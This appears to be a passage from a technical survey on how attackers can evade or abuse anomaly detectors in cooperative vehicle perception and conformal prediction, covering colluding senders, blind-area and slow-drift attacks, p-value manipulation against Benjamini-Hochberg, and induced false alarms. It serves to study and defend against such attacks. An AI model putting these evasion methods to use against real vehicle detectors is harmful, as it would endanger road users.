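Adding scores to a detector can help an attacker who disturbs only one of them, because each score must be tested more strictly to keep the same limit on false alarms. For normally distributed scores, a 5% test on a single score raises an alarm at 1.64 standard deviations above the clean average. With eleven scores and Bonferroni's rule, the threshold for each rises to 2.61, so an attack can shift one score further before it raises an alarm. The usual argument for several scores, that an attacker has to evade all of them at once, does not account for this change. If the thresholds stayed fixed, an extra score could only reduce the attacker's options.

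The detector also uses far fewer scores than there are values an attacker can change. In MADE's simulated tests, each feature map held 262,144 numbers, and the detector used two scores to check it. An attacker who makes small changes and keeps both scores constant gives up only about two of the 262,144 independent directions in which the map can be changed. Some of the remaining directions may be harmless, but the number of scores isn't enough to tell.

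The argument requires every seriously harmful change to push at least one score past its stricter threshold. This is more plausible if the attacker can't alter some of the evidence. For example, a false lidar obstacle has to agree with a camera image, which the attacker may be unable to change, but an attacker who falsifies a map controls both of two scores computed from it.

Tests with attackers who ignore the detector cannot show whether this condition holds. VoteAlign, Wan and Yang's detector, caught at least 99.48% of successful attacks of each of five kinds, but all five kinds targeted only the image classifier. Even among these attacks, the strongest competing detector caught about 96% of one kind and 59% of another. Wan and Yang cite a 2017 paper in which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten detection methods.

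### Colluding senders

MADE checks each sender in isolation, so senders who work together might evade it. Zhao and colleagues tested this by letting one attacker control two or three of the other vehicles and choose their false maps jointly. Each map could then do too little damage to stand out, even though the maps together were harmful. The table shows average precision on the simulated data, where a vehicle that ignores all messages scores 49.56.

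| Defence | Two independent attackers | Two colluding | Three independent attackers | Three colluding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.55 | 20.20 | 15.76 | 14.35 |
| Match loss alone | 55.33 | 53.57 | 48.68 | 45.47 |
| Reconstruction loss alone | 50.96 | 41.09 | 42.69 | 27.48 |
| MADE | 55.98 | 53.79 | 48.51 | 43.97 |
| Oracle | 57.40 | 57.40 | 49.56 | 49.56 |

With two attackers, collusion widens MADE's gap to the oracle from 1.42 to 3.61 points. One honest sender remains, and its data give the ego vehicle a 7.84-point benefit. MADE keeps about 82% of that benefit against independent attackers and 54% against colluding ones. With three attackers, no honest sender remains, and collusion widens the gap from 1.05 to 5.59 points.

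Against three colluders, the match loss alone does better than both scores together. This is probably because MADE applies a stricter threshold when only one score is abnormal, and the reconstruction loss caught too little to make up for that.

Zhao and colleagues describe collusion as an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with the defence in mind. It is only mildly adaptive, because the colluders tried to maximise damage but did not try to keep MADE's two scores low.

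### Changes in the victim's blind areas

Tao and colleagues designed a more deliberate attack to show the weakness of detectors that check one frame at a time. The attack concentrates false data in areas that the ego vehicle's own sensors cover poorly, and it limits how far the resulting detections depart from the truth. This makes it hard for the ego vehicle to distinguish a fake object from a real one that its sensors could not detect.

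The next table compares this attack with projected gradient descent, the standard attack in their tests. In the first two columns, two attackers falsify a quarter of all messages. In the intense setting, three attackers falsify half of them. A vehicle scores 64.08 if it ignores all messages and 80.52 if it collaborates with no attackers present.

| Defence | Standard attack | Blind-area attack | Intense blind-area attack |
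|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.65 | 54.83 | 35.63 |
| MADE | 77.07 | 64.00 | 51.94 |
| CP-Guard | 76.54 | 67.22 | 63.55 |
| ROBOSAC | 73.31 | 68.11 | 60.09 |
| Simple voting | 71.18 | 70.38 | 64.48 |
| GCP | 77.54 | 76.64 | 70.22 |

MADE ranks second of the five defences under the standard attack and last under the blind-area attack, where it performs no better than ignoring every message. In the intense setting it scores 12 points below that baseline, and its score stays between 51.04 and 54.22 as the limits on the attacker's changes vary. The result is worse still under a stricter standard that requires boxes to overlap by 70% instead of 50%, where MADE scores 54.48 with two attackers, compared with 61.99 for a vehicle on its own.

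Hiding weakens the attack. Without any defence, the blind-area attack leaves a precision of 54.83, while the standard attack leaves 36.65. MADE therefore still prevents the greater damage of the standard attack. But a car with MADE that faces the blind-area attack would have done at least as well with collaboration switched off.

GCP held up much better, and here combining spatial and temporal scores helped. Under the blind-area attack, the spatial score alone reached 69.23 and the temporal score alone 66.01, compared with 76.64 for both together. When the attackers colluded, the combined detector still scored 74.28. GCP also stopped 84.5% of attacks that inserted ghost vehicles into the lidar data.

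However, Tao and colleagues designed their attack against earlier detectors that ignore time, then tested it on GCP, which checks movement over several frames. They acknowledge that a "slow-drift" attack, in which false objects move plausibly over a long period, might evade GCP, but they did not test one because they consider such attacks hard to compute in real time. The figure of 76.64 therefore does not estimate GCP's performance against an attacker who knows how it works.

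### Small changes and unknown networks

An attack can go undetected outside a blind area if its effect is small enough. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* argues that blind-area attacks are stealthy but have little impact, since the errors tend to appear far from the victim. Its own attack slightly shifts nearby objects in plain view. Defences that match boxes treat such shifts as normal, and the paper names MADE among the methods that dilute a local change across the whole feature map.

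In the earlier example with two cars, an honest sender had a match loss of 0.10. If a false map reduced the overlap for one car from 0.95 to 0.85, the loss would rise only to 0.15, which may be well within the range of honest senders. A small position error rarely matters for a distant truck, but for a car directly ahead it could determine whether the ego vehicle brakes.

Keeping the networks secret may not help much either. *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (2026) describes an attack prepared on a collection of substitute networks, without access to the victim's own. It got past ROBOSAC and another consensus-based defence, FLD, nearly 100% of the time. Each false message took less than 56 milliseconds to produce, which is shorter than the gap between scans of a lidar running at ten frames a second. The paper also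 proposes a defence, STTrust, which detected more than 90% of attacks in this style, though that rate may not hold against attackers who plan for it.

### Changing a few p-values in a batch

Attackers can also target the BH rule, because each p-value in a batch affects the cutoff for the rest. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg* (Chen, Szechtman and Seri, 2025) considers an attacker who can change c of the m p-values before the rule runs. This attacker sees all the p-values and knows the target α and which inputs are benign. The paper assumes that the benign p-values are independent and uniform.

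In the main attack they analyse, c benign inputs come to look anomalous. They count towards the total that BH needs, so the cutoff rises and other inputs may fall below it too. Let k_c be the number of inputs that BH then flags. Leaving aside the rare case in which fewer than c benign p-values were above α to begin with, the FDR rises by exactly

the expected value of c / k_c.

The size of the increase depends on how many inputs BH would have flagged anyway. If 100 of 1,000 inputs are unmistakable anomalies and α is 0.1, ten changed p-values raise the FDR by about 8 percentage points, from 9% to 17%. If the anomalies instead look just like benign inputs, BH usually flags nothing without the attack, and a single changed p-value often becomes the only flag, which makes the false share 100%. The formula then gives an increase of 1 − α, whatever c is.

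Chen and colleagues also derive a lower bound for anomalies that are only slightly unusual. The bound depends on the probability that BH flags only the altered inputs (k_c = c). For one changed value among 1,000 inputs with no detectable anomalies, that probability is about 81%, not far below the true increase of 90 percentage points.

Their simulations used batches of 1,000 with 100 anomalies and a target of 10%. The table shows the FDR for anomalies whose scores are higher by zero, one or two standard deviations.

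| Benign p-values changed | No shift | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 1 | 99% | 75% | 14% |
| 10 | 99% | 84% | 36% |
| 100 | 99% | 91% | 72% |

For a shift of 1, the attacker's best single change raised the FDR to 77.5% while moving the underlying score by only about half a standard deviation on average. An attacker who does not know which inputs are benign does nearly as well when most inputs are benign.

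Chen and colleagues then applied the attack to conformal p-values for credit card transactions. They used about 142,000 genuine transactions for calibration and tested batches of 900 genuine and 100 fraudulent ones. Five changes to the p-values raised the FDR from 8% to 17%, ten raised it from 9% to 23%, and twenty raised it from 9% to 31%. Because they altered the p-values directly, the experiment does not show how hard it would be to create transactions that produce the altered values.

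The damage can be smaller than these percentages suggest. An FDR of 75% after one change comes mostly from batches with a single flag, where the reviewer wastes one check. The result also depends on counting an altered input as benign. That makes sense for a genuine transaction that somebody made look suspicious, but a lidar scan altered by an attacker is manipulated, so flagging it is correct. According to the paper's proof, untouched benign inputs keep the same expected share of the flags as before the attack, here 9%, but their number grows with the total number of flags. In the test with twenty changes, BH flagged about 89 transactions instead of 58, and the number of untouched genuine ones among them rose from roughly five to eight.

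### Causing alarms on purpose

An attacker may want to trigger the alarm. If a car brakes hard whenever its detector flags a scan, an attacker can stop the car by making a scan look odd, which is much easier than creating a convincing fake obstacle. Even the crude lidar spoofing that failed to produce a fake obstacle in early tests might well raise the detection score enough to stop the car.

An alarm that an attacker triggers on purpose does not violate the false alarm guarantee, because the scan really was manipulated. The guarantee therefore does not limit how often a car stops for this reason, which depends on how often attackers try and how the car responds to an alarm. An attacker gains less if the car discards one frame or slows down gradually than if it makes an emergency stop, as long as repeated alarms do not have the same effect as an emergency stop.

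When vehicles share data, the attacker would aim to make the ego vehicle reject honest senders. MADE tests each sender separately, so a malicious sender who behaves suspiciously only gets itself excluded. GCP uses BH, which links the senders' tests, so an attacker who sends obvious fakes also raises the chance that GCP excludes honest senders.

Neither detector helps if the attacker spoofs the ego vehicle's own lidar. Data from every honest sender would then seem inconsistent with the vehicle's own. If the vehicle rejected all the senders, it would lose the 16 points of precision that sharing provides in GCP's tests and would have to rely on the spoofed lidar.

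### Guarantees against limited changes

Some methods guarantee the coverage of prediction sets against an attacker who can change an input only within stated limits. Coverage is the chance that a set contains the true label. An attack can raise the true label's nonconformity score until the label drops out of the set.

Li (2026), in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, gives an exact expression for the resulting loss. Let S be the clean score of the true label, q the threshold, and G the largest amount by which the attacker can raise that score. In the worst case, coverage falls by

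P(q − G < S ≤ q),

which is the share of inputs whose scores lie close enough to the threshold for the attacker to push them over it. If S is normally distributed, the target is 95% and G is always a tenth of a standard deviation, the loss is 1.1 percentage points.

To use this in advance, an engineer needs an upper limit B on G. One way to get it is to bound how fast the network's output can change with its input (its Lipschitz constant) and multiply that bound by the largest change the attacker can make. Another is randomized smoothing, which averages the score over many noisy copies of an input so that a small change to the input cannot shift the average far. Raising the threshold by B restores the coverage but makes the prediction sets larger.

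Calibrating on perturbed inputs is simpler. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, attack the calibration data and study coverage when the real attack has a different strength. In their analysis of small attacks, coverage stays within a chosen tolerance, such as 87–93% for a 90% target, over a range of attack strengths. A stronger calibration attack moves this range of strengths upwards without widening it. The range is narrower for models more sensitive to changes in the input.

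Li tested this on language models that classify network traffic, with a target coverage of 95%. After random changes to features that an attacker could control, prediction sets based on thresholds from clean data contained the true label only 85%, 39% and 9% of the time on three data sets. Calibrating on traffic with the same kind of changes raised coverage to about 95% on all three. On the second data set, however, the prediction sets then contained 4.2 of the five possible labels on average, which made them hardly useful.

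The repair also depended on the attacker choosing changes at random. When the attacker could query the model's score and pick the most damaging of 20 changes, coverage on the second data set fell to about 87% for one model and 76–79% for another.

Li's strongest defence uses only features that the attacker cannot influence, directly or indirectly. The guarantee then holds exactly, and none of 180 attack attempts altered the model's input. When the model used all features, the same kind of attack reduced coverage to less than 1%. Restricting the features lowered accuracy on clean traffic by 7 to 14 percentage points.

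### From prediction sets to detection p-values

The robust methods that Li and Qian and Xing review all concern prediction sets, not detection p-values. Applying them to detection is not straightforward, because they make sure that an attacked input still passes as normal. A lidar detector calibrated on attacked scans would treat those attacks as ordinary data and flag them no more often than its false alarm limit allows.

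The margin does have a direct use against induced false alarms. If an attacker can raise a benign scan's score by at most B, the detector can subtract B from the new score before ranking it:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as the new score minus B) / (n + 1).

This p-value is never smaller than the ordinary p-value of the unaltered scan, so it remains valid after the attack. Guarding against missed attacks requires the opposite correction, adding B to the new score. Any scan that would have set off the alarm before the attack then still sets it off if the attacker lowers its score by up to B.

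The two corrections work against each other. The table assumes that clean scores follow a standard normal distribution, that anomalies score three standard deviations higher, and that the attacker can move any score by one standard deviation. The ordinary alarm is set at 1%.

| Alarm | False alarms, no interference | False alarms, clean scores raised | Anomalies caught, no interference | Anomalies caught, scores lowered |
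|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0% | 9.2% | 75% | 37% |
| Margin against induced alarms | 0.04% | 1.0% | 37% | 9% |
| Margin against missed attacks | 9.2% | 37% | 95% | 75% |

At ten scans a second, a false alarm probability of 9.2% means about 3,300 false alarms an hour, so the last row is of little use in a car unless B is much smaller.

Making B small also makes it harder to detect the many attacks that start from a clean input and change it slightly. The second margin doesn't cover these attacks, because it protects only against an attacker who disguises something that already looked odd, such as a phantom car. If no permitted change can move the score by more than half a standard deviation, the score stays close to its clean value, and a 1% alarm without a margin catches at most 3.4% of these slight changes. If the score uses only features that the attacker cannot influence, the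 attack doesn't change it at all. Detecting small manipulations requires a score that reacts strongly to them, which these certificates rule out.
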